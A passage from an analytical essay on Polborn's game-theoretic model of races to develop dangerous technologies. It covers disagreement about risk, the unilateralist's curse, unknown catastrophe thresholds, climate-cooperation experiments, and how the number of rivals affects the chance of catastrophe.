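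In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling, and its loss is proportional to how far the actual amount is from that. Too much cooling may be worse than too little by the same amount. Suppose three equally large countries want 1, 2 and 5 units, and each unit too many adds 0.75 to a country's loss, while each unit too few adds 0.25. Acting alone, the third country provides 5 units, so the first country loses 3, the second loses 2.25 and the third loses nothing. Their combined loss is 5.25, compared with 2 if there were no cooling at all. The best amount for the group is 1 unit, with a combined loss of 1.25.

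Weitzman proves that a voting rule can produce the best amount in this model. With these penalties, an increase in cooling would need at least three quarters of the votes, and a decrease at least one quarter. In the example, two thirds of the voters want to go from 1 unit to 2, which falls short of the three quarters required. Starting from 5 units, the two countries that want less could bring the amount down. He admits that the proposal is naive about international politics, because few international votes bind the countries that lose them.

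The free driver and the most reckless player both have the most extreme preferences in their group, but the free driver gets exactly what it wants. It also acts alone, because the other countries do not add particles to keep up, whereas Polborn's cautious players drop their restrictions to avoid losing the contest. Polborn's players would all vote for a safe level if it applied equally to everyone, since each would still have the same chance of winning, but they have no way to make each other keep to it.

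The free driver's power depends on nobody else being able to undo its work. But *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) estimates that a country could cancel the cooling within five years by deliberately letting more methane leak from its natural gas production. If so, the country that wants the most cooling would no longer decide alone, though the result might be conflict instead of compromise. Polborn's cautious players, however, cannot cancel the danger from somebody else's technology, no matter how tightly they restrict their own.

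### When players disagree about the danger

The proof assumed that all the players believe in the same risk curve, which is a strong assumption about a danger nobody has measured. Business leaders evidently disagree about the danger. Polborn cites a survey at a 2023 Yale summit in which 42 percent of the invited chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

A simple extension of the game shows that the assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two players both have a prize ratio of 0.5, and decisiveness is 1. The first believes each unit of x adds one percentage point of risk, and the second believes it adds half a point. Both know they disagree, and neither changes its mind.

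If both players held the first player's view, they could stop at a level of 9.1. But the second player is willing to go on until it believes the risk is 9.1 percent, which on its risk curve happens at 18.2, so the lowest level that can last doubles. The first player follows it to 18.2, because catching up adds no danger on anyone's risk curve. The first player now believes the chance of catastrophe is 18.2 percent, and by its own estimate its expected payoff has fallen from about 0.14 to 0.02.

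A stronger desire to win could have had the same effect. If both players shared the first player's view of the danger, the second would need a prize ratio of 1.6 to go as far as 18.2, and Polborn thinks almost nobody's ratio is above 1. So a player who is only twice as optimistic as their rival can act as recklessly as one whose desire to win is extremely rare.

When beliefs differ, the player who would stop last decides, whatever its reason for continuing. Even a player who cares little about the prize can be the last to stop. For example, a player with a ratio of 0.1 would decide instead of a rival with a ratio of 0.5 if it thought the danger rose only about a quarter as fast as the rival thought.

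When players agree on the danger and all come to see more of it, they stop early enough to keep the risk the same. Disagreement also removes this, one of the more reassuring features of the game. If only the pessimist becomes more worried, the level does not change, because the optimist still decides it, and the pessimist now believes the risk is larger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Optimism has a similar effect among people who are not competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the action happens even if only one person thinks it is a good idea.

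One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by the size of a typical error (one standard deviation). A single person would wrongly approve it about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves is about half, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. Nobody has to be biased for this to happen, because the decision follows the highest estimate, which is usually too high even when the average is very good.

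In Polborn's game, the players agree about the danger but want different things, so the most reckless player need not be mistaken, and sharing information would not change what anyone does. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the players have a common goal, and sharing information could solve their problem entirely. Their model also has a single action that somebody either takes or does not take, while Polborn's players choose how far to go, and the others have a reason to follow the most reckless one.

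Geoengineering could go wrong in both ways. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. Better evidence might stop that country if it has underestimated the harm, but would make no difference if it is a free driver, meaning that it would benefit at the others' expense.

One case from the early history of the atomic bomb is harder to classify. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany would probably build a bomb and confided in his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, a mistake about a rival rather than the technology, and left the Manhattan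 Project.

People can correct for the curse without talking to each other. Before acting, each should assume that their own estimate is the most favourable in the group, and ask how good the action is likely to be in that case. Sensible bidders at an auction do the same, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a person should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 typical errors above zero in a group of two, or at least one typical error above zero in a group of four.

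This advice would also help an optimist in a safety race. A developer who thinks the danger is half what its rivals believe should suspect that its own estimate is wrong, and it has a selfish reason to, because it would die in the catastrophe too. The advice would not restrain a player who has judged the danger correctly and is willing to accept it for the prize.

### When going further costs money

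In the version of Polborn's game where raising x costs money, a player who values winning much less than the others may choose a lower x than they do. When all the players choose the same x, the most eager player again determines whether that choice can last. But if raising x further is expensive enough, high decisiveness no longer guarantees maximal recklessness. Otherwise, he expects the main results to hold.

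He does not calculate an example, and doing so suggests that more changes than he expects. Take two players with prize ratios of 0.5 and 0.1, a decisiveness of 1 and the usual straight-line risk. Each unit of x costs a player 0.002, win or lose, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. Both players will now stay at the same level of x only if it is between 7.9 and 11.1. Below 7.9, the more reckless player wants to go further, and so still determines how safe the race can be. Above 11.1, the more cautious player prefers to save money by falling behind, which now limits how dangerous the race can become. Maximal recklessness is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

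If each unit costs 0.005, the players cannot settle at the same level. The eager player goes to 6.4 and the cautious one stops at 4.6, so the chance of catastrophe is 6.4 percent, and the eager player wins 58 percent of the time if they survive. The cautious player's preferences now affect the risk even though it is behind. If its prize ratio fell from 0.1 to 0.05, it would drop back to 1.9. The eager player would then have less need to push ahead and would stop at 5.0, which would lower the risk to 5.0 percent. When units are free, the same change would leave the risk at 9.1 percent.

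## What not knowing the threshold does

A race in Polborn's game is dangerous because the players both want to win and do not know how far they can safely go. If they knew exactly where the threshold was, even very reckless players could compete without risk.

### If the players knew the threshold

Suppose two players can each choose any whole number as their activity level, and both know the technology destroys everyone if either reaches 50. If both are at 49, each has an even chance of winning. Neither will move, because going up to 50 would kill them both and going down to 48 would only lower that player's chance of winning.

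This holds for any prize ratio and any decisiveness. A player at 49 can expect half the prize, while a player who goes to 50 gets −1 and has no chance of winning the prize, so even a player with a prize ratio of 1,000 would stop at 49. The most reckless player therefore stops at the same point as everyone else and has no special influence.

Knowing the threshold does not guarantee safety. A player who expects the rival to go past 50 expects to die whatever it does, so it has no reason to hold back. Stopping at 49 also leaves no margin for error, so a player who cannot control its own level precisely is in much the same position as one who does not know the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) points out, for example, that even if scientists found the exact temperature at which disaster begins, countries could control only their emissions,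 whose effect on temperature is uncertain.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both players have a prize ratio of 0.1, and decisiveness is 30, so a player with a 5 percent lead wins about four times out of five. Polborn uses these values in one of his charts. In the best equilibrium both players stop at 41.7, so the chance of catastrophe is 41.7 percent. At that prize ratio, neither player would accept a risk above 9.1 percent even for certain victory, yet they end up with more than four times that risk and only an even chance of winning if they survive.

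### Why some risk always remains

Every equilibrium in Polborn's game involves some risk of catastrophe as long as any player values winning, because the risk rises gradually from zero at the edge of the safe range.

Suppose both players are at 40 and everyone knows that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. The danger then starts abruptly, and going up by a tenth of a unit adds half a percentage point of risk. It also raises a player's chance of winning by about 1.9 points, but with a prize ratio of 0.1, that gain is worth less than 0.2 points of risk. Neither player moves, so staying at 40 is an equilibrium with no risk.

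Suppose instead that the threshold is most likely to be near 50 and becomes steadily less likely towards 40 and 60. The same tenth of a unit now adds only 0.005 percentage points of risk, and the gain is worth more than thirty times that, so both players go further. A step half as long would give about half the gain but only a quarter of the danger, so some first step is worth taking however small the prize is.

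But the risk they take can be very small. In this second case the players stop at about 41.7, where the chance of catastrophe is 1.4 percent. If the same kind of curve stretched from 0 to 100, with its peak still at 50, the risk would be 26 percent. With a range of 40 to 60 and a prize ratio of 0.001, it would be less than two in a million. Polborn's result that players always take some risk therefore depends on the exact shape of the curve at its lower end, and we can infer little from it about how much risk they take. The amount of risk depends much more on the width of the range.

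### The value of narrowing the range

The next table returns to the case in which every point in the range is equally likely. The players' prize ratios are still 0.1, and the decisiveness is still 30. The first row comes from Polborn's paper, and the other rows follow from his formulas.

| The threshold lies between | Players stop at | Chance of catastrophe | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
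| 0 and 100 | 41.7 | 41.7% | −0.39 |
| 10 and 90 | 37.5 | 34.4% | −0.31 |
| 20 and 80 | 33.3 | 22.2% | −0.18 |
| 30 and 70 | 30 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 40 and 60 | 40 | 0% | 0.05 |

An equilibrium without risk exists once the range is narrower than about 29 to 71, because the danger then rises quickly enough at the bottom of the range to outweigh the advantage of a small lead. The players can therefore avoid the risk without knowing the threshold very accurately, but they won't necessarily do so. With a range of 40 to 60, both stopping at 50 is also an equilibrium, and it kills them half the time.

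In this example, the players stop at 41.7 percent of the highest possible threshold, or at the lowest possible threshold if that is higher. Evidence that rules out only high thresholds therefore leaves the risk unchanged. If the players learned that the threshold was between 0 and 50, they would stop at 20.8 and still face a risk of 41.7 percent.

A test that could bring this bad news is still well worth running. Suppose a harmless experiment can show both players whether the threshold is above or below 50. If it is above, they can both stop at 50 with no risk. If it is below, the risk is 41.7 percent. Averaged over the two results, the risk is 20.8 percent, half of what it would be without the test. Without it, both players would go to 41.7, which is fatal in most cases where the threshold is below 50.

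Research does not always make a race safer. By 1942, better estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed had convinced governments that extra effort could win the race. An experiment that shows where a technology becomes deadly can make the race safer, but it may well also show how to build the technology, which can make the race more decisive.

### Climate treaties

Most of the research on unknown thresholds uses games about climate change and shared resources, where the threshold applies to the total of everyone's actions. Each country that cuts its emissions makes everyone a little safer, and one country can make up for another by cutting more. In Polborn's game, the threshold applies to the highest single action, so holding back while a rival goes further makes nobody safer.

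*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses a group of identical countries that can each pay to cut emissions. If their total cuts fall below a threshold, every country suffers a catastrophic loss. When they know the threshold and the loss is large enough, they can share the cuts equally and no country gains by cutting less, because even a slightly smaller cut would cause the catastrophe. Barrett describes this as nature enforcing the agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, cutting slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others.

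In one of his examples, uncertainty about the threshold hardly changes what is best for the group, but it makes countries far less likely to do it. Twenty countries need to cut 600 units between them to prevent a catastrophe. Preventing it is best for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but they will keep to their shares without enforcement only if each would lose at least 421. If they know only that the required amount lies between 550 and 650, cutting the full 650 is best for the group if each would otherwise lose at least 78, but they will do their shares voluntarily only if each would lose at least 3,150.

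The payoffs in Barrett's model imply the figure of 3,150, but his table gives 9,923. For a range of only 590 to 610, the table gives 8,703 where the payoffs imply 590. The higher figures appear to be a mistake. With that narrow range and a loss of 600, a country that did less than its share by any amount would lose more than it saved. The difference matters for the value of research, because Barrett's table suggests that even very slight uncertainty ruins cooperation. On the corrected figures, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the width of the range, so a narrow range does little damage.

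Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in his model, since the countries use the average loss. The same is true in Polborn's game, where the players care only about expected payoffs. Barrett jokes that the world could solve its problem by building a doomsday machine, which would add a new danger but set off its catastrophe at a known concentration of greenhouse gases.

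### Experiments with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg tested these ideas with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in forty groups of ten. Each student had 20 poker chips to keep or give to the group. The first ten cost 10 cents each to give, and the other ten €1 each. Every chip given earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group gave too few chips, everyone lost about €15. After five practice rounds, the students played once for real. They first made non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, then made their choices.

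In the simplest version, the students knew their group had to give 150 chips. If everyone gives 15, a student who keeps one more chip saves €1 and loses €15. In another version, the required number was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel on the computer decided it afterwards. Giving one more expensive chip then costs the giver €1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Each of the ten members gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the 5 that every chip earns, for a total of €2. The group therefore does best if everyone gives everything, even though each member would earn most by giving nothing.

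When the students knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. Each of the other two failed because one member gave much less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold, but the size of the loss varied from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. Twenty other groups did not know the threshold, and for half of them the size of the loss was uncertain too. Sixteen gave so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent. On average, groups gave about 150 chips when they knew the threshold and just under 80 when they did not.

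The students who did not know the threshold understood that the group should give more. They proposed higher targets on average, about 166 chips instead of 150, but most then gave less than they had promised. A questionnaire suggests that they used their proposals and promises mainly to encourage others to give.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) measured how narrow the range has to be, using the same game with five ranges, all centred on 150, and ten groups for each. In theory, everyone giving enough to be completely safe is an equilibrium only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips. In a wider range, one chip reduces the risk too little to be worth €1 to the person who gives it.

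| The threshold lies between | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups suffered the loss. The change comes where the theory predicts, though ten groups per range is a small sample. The first and last rows are identical to the 2012 results and seem to come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the three rows between them.

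Polborn's game also has a dividing line, for a similar reason. In the example with prize ratios of 0.1, the edge is dangerous enough to stop the players only if the range is narrower than about 41 units. But narrowing the range helps more gradually there. Going from 0–100 to 20–80 cuts the risk by almost half, while in the experiment, going from 100–200 to 140–160 saved nobody. Every expensive chip in the experiment cost the same and reduced the risk by the same amount, so either all of them were worth giving or none were. In Polborn's game, each further step adds more danger, relative to the remaining chance of survival, than the step before it, and the players stop partway through the range.

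The experiments are weaker evidence about safety races than about climate treaties. The students were deciding whether to pay for everybody's safety, and they had no rival to beat and no prize to win. The spinning wheel also made every number in the range equally likely, so the danger started abruptly. Barrett notes that with most other distributions, countries could not be expected to remove the risk entirely. The lesson that people stop at a sharp threshold and ignore a blurred one probably applies to races too, because it does not depend on whether people pay for safety or give up strength for it. But the experiments can't tell us how wide the range must be before cooperation breaks down in a race.

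Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They warn that signs of an approaching threshold might not narrow such a range enough, or might come too late for countries to act on them. They therefore recommend other ways to enforce a treaty, such as the trade restrictions that helped to protect the ozone layer.

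### Pools of unknown size

An older group of experiments is closer to a race, because the players are tempted to take more rather than pay less. In *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas*, Rapoport and Suleiman (1992) study people who share a pool of unknown size. Each person privately requests an amount. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

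Suppose five people share a pool that holds between 300 and 700 units, with every amount equally likely, and they get nothing if they ask for more than it holds. In equilibrium each asks for a sixth of 700, and the total of about 583 exceeds the pool 71 percent of the time. With a range of 400 to 600, the total is 500 and they get nothing half the time. With a range of 460 to 540, they can ask for exactly 460 between them and run no risk. For ranges centred on 500, the risk disappears once the range narrows to about 455 to 545.

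Two experiments with groups of five in *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1995) supported the main predictions of this theory. According to *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2014), people asked for significantly more when they were less certain of the pool's size, but this is not necessarily reckless when they play only once. If a pool holds between 100 and 900 units, even a group acting as one person should ask for 450, because asking for only 100 would probably leave most of the pool unused.

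Botelho and colleagues therefore let the game go on for up to ten periods and ended it as soon as a group asked for too much, so that the group also lost its future income. They had 114 students in groups of six play this game thirty times without communicating. The pool held between 150 and 850 units in each period for ten of the groups, and between 270 and 730 for the other nine. Asking only for the amount that was certain to be there would have earned them at least 91 percent of the highest possible expected income.

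Very few groups did so. With the wider range, 55 percent of games ended in the first period, and only one game in 300 lasted all ten. With the narrower range, 46 percent ended in the first period, and 7 of 270 lasted all ten. Narrowing the range helped, but most groups still destroyed the pool quickly. This is consistent with the success of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with ranges of ten chips or less, because even the narrower range here was far too wide for the safe choice to be an equilibrium. The students in Magdeburg could also tell each other their plans.

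People in all these experiments at least knew the probabilities, but nobody could write down a reliable risk curve for a new technology. Aflaki's *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons* extends the theory of shared pools. According to the summary in Diekert's *Threatening thresholds* (2017), it finds that more uncertainty makes people take more from the pool, but that not knowing the probabilities may make them take less. Polborn's game cannot show whether not knowing the probabilities would make a race safer, because its players all agree on one risk curve.

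### Learning by going further

Polborn's players choose once, but real developers can go a little further, see what happens and then decide again. Diekert analyses this possibility for a shared resource. One of his examples is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will permanently ruin if its users take too much in one year. They know their present use is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. If they take more and the reservoir survives, they learn the new amount is safe as well, but not how close they have come to the threshold.

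Diekert finds a cautious equilibrium in which the users increase their consumption once or not at all. Reaching a given level in two steps would be just as dangerous as reaching it in one, and would delay the benefit. If they survive the increase, they stay at the new level for good. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone expects the others to empty the reservoir and so tries to empty it too.

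The more the users already know to be safe, the less risk they take, because they have more to lose. If they know enough is safe, they take no risk at all. Suppose five users each value next year's benefits at 80 percent of this year's, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and the whole reservoir. If they know that taking 40 percent is safe, they go up to 58 percent in the cautious equilibrium, with a 31 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. A single owner would stay at 40. If the five users know that taking 55 percent is safe, they stay there. These percentages follow from Diekert's formulas for one of his examples.

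Diekert therefore concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears when players can act repeatedly. They do not know the threshold, but they know that the level they have tested is safe, and the danger begins abruptly beyond it, even if the original risk curve was smooth.

The same reasoning weakens Polborn's claim that some risk always remains. He assumes that everyone knows a safe range and that the danger beyond it starts gradually. That is plausible if the players know the range from theory, but if they know it because somebody has already gone that far and survived, the danger just beyond it will usually start abruptly. If the two players who stopped at 41.7 survive and play again with the same threshold, they know that 41.7 is safe. Going further is no more attractive than before, so they can stay there and face no risk after the first round.

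Real technologies usually improve in stages because nobody can jump straight to the level they want. Diekert shows that when the size of each step is limited, the users take several smaller steps and stop earlier overall. He also considers harm that appears only after a delay, as when seawater takes years to reach a well. It is still best to take any risk at the beginning, but a first year without harm no longer proves that the new level is safe. The users may already have crossed the threshold, in which case stopping there would not prevent the harm.

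## Why more rivals can lower the risk

Most of the races discussed so far have two players, which Polborn finds is the most dangerous number. In the usual example, each player has a prize ratio of 0.5, decisiveness is 1 and the risk rises in a straight line. In the best equilibrium, two players run a 9.1 percent risk of catastrophe, three run 8.7 percent, five run 6.8 percent and ten run 4.1 percent. More players lower the risk only in the best equilibrium, since any number of players can still end up at maximal recklessness. The result also requires the most reckless player's prize ratio to be no higher than 1 and to stay the same as others join.

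### What an extra rival changes

With one opponent, a player who goes one percent further raises their chance of winning from 50 to 50.25 percent. With nine opponents, the same step raises it only from 10 to 10.09 percent, because a small lead is less likely to decide the outcome when many others might get lucky. The increase, α(N−1)/N² percentage points, is largest with two players (N = 2).

With more rivals, each player also loses slightly less in a catastrophe, because the prize each could otherwise expect, π/N, is smaller. With a prize ratio of 0.5, the total loss is 1.25 for each player when there are two and 1.05 when there are ten. This effect alone would make players more reckless.

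But most of that loss is the player's own death, which counts as 1 however many players there are. Going from two players to ten therefore cuts the gain from a small lead by 64 percent but the loss from a catastrophe by only 16 percent, so the players stop earlier.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. In the marginal condition, α(N−1)π / (N(N+π)) ≤ ε(x), the number of players appears only on the left. When N rises by one, the left side changes by απ times a fraction with a positive denominator and this numerator:

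π + 1 + N − N²

Adding a player to a race of N therefore lowers the left side if π is below N² − N − 1. That limit is 1 when going from two players to three, 5 from three to four, and 11 from four to five. So if π is below 1, every player after the second lowers the left side, and the players can stop at a lower level than before. If π is exactly 1, the risk is the same with two players as with three.

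The marginal condition covers only small steps, not large jumps, so more rivals can still raise the risk in a more decisive contest even if π is below 1. This does not affect the figures above, because with a decisiveness of 1 and a linear risk, a large jump never benefits a rival when a small step does not.

Adding a third player lowers the risk only slightly, by about as much as lowering the more reckless player's prize ratio from 0.5 to 0.47 in a two-player race. But removing one of the two players would eliminate the risk. Polborn concludes only that having many developers is not necessarily bad for safety.

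### Effort in ordinary contests

Economists have long known a similar result about Tullock contests in which effort costs money. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón finds that if n contestants compete for a prize worth V and decisiveness α is at most 1, each spends α(n−1)V/n². The table shows spending for a prize worth 100 euros and a decisiveness of 1.

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected profit |
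|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each contestant spends less as the number of contestants grows, but total spending rises. Corchón proves that individual effort also falls in a wider class of contests, where each further unit of effort improves a contestant's position no more than the one before and costs at least as much.

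The factor (n−1)/n² also describes the value of a small lead in Polborn's game. When firms lobby for a licence, all their spending is wasted, so the waste grows as more firms join, whereas the danger in Polborn's game depends on what each player does and not on the total. Polborn's result, which he calls surprising, is much less so to readers who know how effort in a contest depends on the number of contestants.

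The total still matters to the players. In the example, the expected number of players killed rises from 0.18 with two players to 0.41 with ten, and each player's expected payoff falls from 0.14 to less than 0.01. The payoff falls partly because more players are competing for the same prize, and partly because the danger grows. Compared with a safe race among the same number of players, the danger reduces each player's expected payoff by 45 percent with two players and 86 percent with ten. No player would therefore want another rival to join. The benefit goes to people outside the race, who would die in a catastrophe but have no chance of the prize.

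### Other kinds of luck

Whether individual effort falls as rivals join also depends on how luck is distributed. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies contests in which performance is effort plus luck, and the best performance wins. A Tullock contest is equivalent to a contest of this kind with one particular distribution of luck. If luck is uniform, meaning that every amount within some range is equally likely, individual effort is the same for any number of contestants from two up. If the distribution is symmetric, like a bell curve, each contestant tries exactly as hard against two rivals as against one. If large amounts of luck are more common than small ones, each contestant tries harder as others join.

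These differences would affect Polborn's result. With symmetric luck, a small lead is worth as much against two opponents as against one, but each player loses slightly less in a catastrophe when there are three players than when there are two, so three players take more risk. We can put other kinds of luck into the marginal condition, adjusted so that two players still run a 9.1 percent risk, though neither paper makes this calculation. In Polborn's game, luck multiplies a player's strength, so the distributions here describe the logarithm of luck. With a bell curve, three players run a 9.7 percent risk, five run 8.6 percent and ten run 6.1 percent. With a uniform distribution, the risk rises with every new player and reaches 10.6 percent with ten.

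It is unclear which kind of luck decides technology races. Ryvkin and Drugov note that the value of inventions has heavy tails, meaning that a few rare breakthroughs are worth far more than all the rest. With luck like that, even total effort can fall as contestants join, which would favour Polborn's result. But they also note that almost no empirical research exists on how the distribution of luck affects contests.

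Corchón raises another doubt about using the Tullock formula for three or more contestants. The formula assumes that a newcomer does not change the other contestants' relative chances of winning, but in a football league it easily can. In his example, Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their two matches, so it would certainly win a league of two. When Team 3 joins, Team 2 beats Team 3 twice, while Team 1 is equally likely to win or lose both its matches against Team 3. Teams 1 and 2 now each win the league half the time. In a technology race, a newcomer might similarly hurt one leading developer much more than another, and Polborn's formula does not allow for that.

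### The comparison with pollution

Two features explain the contrast with overfishing and pollution. Each player bears the full loss from a catastrophe, and the highest level triggers the catastrophe. Polborn mainly credits the first, but changing one feature at a time, which Polborn does not do, shows that the second also matters.

First, let the total of all the players' levels trigger the catastrophe, as with factories that release the same gas. A player who goes up by one percent now raises the total by only 1/N percent, so the chance of survival falls by ε/N percent instead of ε percent. The value of a small lead and the cost of a catastrophe stay the same. Going higher does not pay if

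α(N−1)π / N² ≤ (ε/N) × (1 + π/N)

which simplifies to

α(N−1)π / (N+π) ≤ ε

where ε is now the survival elasticity for the total. The left side is N times larger than in Polborn's game, and it rises with N whatever the prize ratio is.

Suppose again that the highest level triggers the catastrophe, but that the catastrophe now destroys something the players own together, such as a warehouse. They split a fixed loss of 2, so each loses 2/N. This matches the original game when there are two players, and each player has less to lose as N grows. The left side becomes α(N−1)π / (N(2+π)), which also rises with N.

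The table shows the chance of catastrophe in all three cases, for a prize ratio of 0.5, a decisiveness of 1 and a straight-line risk.

| Players | Highest level triggers it, each loses 1 | Total triggers it, each loses 1 | Highest level triggers it, players divide a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 26.7% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 30.0% | 15.3% |

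Extra players lower the risk only in the first column, where the highest level triggers the catastrophe and everybody bears the full loss. In the pollution case, each player becomes more careful as others join, adding 8.3 units to the total when there are two players but only 3 when there are ten. The total still grows because there are five times as many players.

In the pollution case, a player who cuts back alone makes everyone a little safer. If all the players are above the level in the table, each gains by reducing its own, so a high level cannot last merely because the players expect it of each other. In Polborn's game it can, so ten players could be at a risk of 4.1 percent or stuck at 80 percent.

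### When losing is almost as bad as dying

A player can have a very high prize ratio because defeat seems hardly better than catastrophe. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 100, a player who values defeat at 50 has a ratio of 1. If defeat is worth 10, the ratio is 9, and if it is worth 1, the ratio is 99. A ratio above 1 means that the player values defeat closer to catastrophe than to victory.

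The next table gives the risk in the best equilibrium for different ratios, again with a decisiveness of 1 and a straight-line risk.

| Prize ratio | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 39.3% | 43.2% | 45.0% |

As the ratio grows, the left side of the marginal condition approaches α(N−1)/N, which rises with each added player. A player who considers losing as bad as dying cares only about the chance of both surviving and winning. Going one percent further lowers the chance of survival by ε percent, however many rivals there are. With one opponent, it raises the chance of winning from 50 to 50.25 percent, a relative increase of 0.5 percent. With nine opponents, it raises the chance from 10 to 10.09 percent, a relative increase of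 0.9 percent. Only the relative increase matters to this player, and it is larger with nine opponents even though the gain in percentage points is smaller.

If N did not have to be a whole number, the left side would be highest at N = 1 + √(1+π). The worst number of players is therefore two when the ratio π is small, three when it is 3 and eleven when it is 99.

Even so, a large enough group of players is always safer than two. By the marginal condition, N players run less risk than two if the prize ratio is below N − 2, whatever the decisiveness. Ten players are safer than two if the ratio is below 8, but with a ratio of 99 it would take more than 101 players. Three players become slightly riskier than two when the ratio passes Polborn's limit of 1, but little else changes. With a ratio of 2, the risk is 20 percent for two players, 21 percent for three and 13 percent for ten.

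Polborn's scale assumes that catastrophe is the worst outcome, so it does not cover a player who prefers catastrophe to defeat. Extra rivals are especially dangerous for this player. Suppose victory is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and defeat −10. In a race between eleven equal players, the one chance in eleven of victory exactly offsets the ten chances in eleven of defeat. The race is then worth 0 on average to this player, the same as catastrophe, so the fear of catastrophe no longer holds the player back.

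### How realistic the limit is

Polborn calls a ratio below 1 a "quite mild" assumption, since he thinks almost everybody would refuse the coin toss between victory and catastrophe. In his game, those who refuse must live in a world where a rival has won. Polborn calls this alternative the status quo, but it could be much worse than that, and his argument is convincing if people who refuse can go back to their ordinary lives. Companies usually can lose without such harm, since their owners lose money and their staff find other jobs, so their ratio should be far below 1. The ratio could be much higher for a country that expects its enemy to conquer it.

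Cold War opinion polls give some idea of how people see that choice. During the Berlin crisis, Britain's Gallup poll asked whether people would rather be "Red than dead". According to Time magazine, which called the question loaded, 31 percent chose Red, 21 percent preferred nuclear war to Communist subjugation, and 48 percent refused to answer. Only 3 percent of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war. If the 21 percent meant what they said, most of them preferred probable death to defeat, which implies a ratio well above 1.

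Americans may have been more willing to fight. *Better Dead Than Red*, a page on the history of civil defence, mentions a 1961 poll in which 82 percent of them preferred nuclear war to communism. Many of them probably did not expect to die, though. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Gallup asked Americans about their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war, and 52 percent called them poor, 37 percent "just 50-50" and 5 percent very good. But even someone who puts the chances at 50-50 and still prefers war to communism is accepting the coin toss that Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse.

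These answers are weak evidence about what people would really do. It is easy to sound brave to a pollster, and only one in eight people in the British poll thought Berlin itself was worth a nuclear war. They may also have been thinking of their own deaths, not the end of humanity. Bertrand Russell, who in 1958 described the choice as one between Communist domination and the end of humanity, considered domination the lesser evil. Still, the polls make it doubtful that almost everyone has a ratio below 1 when losing means foreign rule.

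Polborn's result depends on the highest ratio in the race, so it is not enough for almost every possible leader to have a ratio of 1 or less. If 5 percent of possible leaders had a ratio above 1 and each player's leader were chosen at random, a race between five players would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one of them.

For states, the ratio probably depends on how hostile they are to each other. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology dangerous to both, and examines how their willingness to cut corners on safety depends on their technical knowledge, how much performance they give up for safety, and the enmity between them. In Polborn's game, enmity would raise the prize ratio, because a state that fears what its rival would do after winning has less to lose from a catastrophe. A limit of 1 is plausible for states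 that expect to be left alone after losing, but not for enemies in a war of survival. Leaders may also have much higher ratios than their citizens. A leader whom the victors would execute has little reason to prefer defeat to catastrophe, even if most of the country could tolerate defeat.

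## When more rivals raise the risk in the same game

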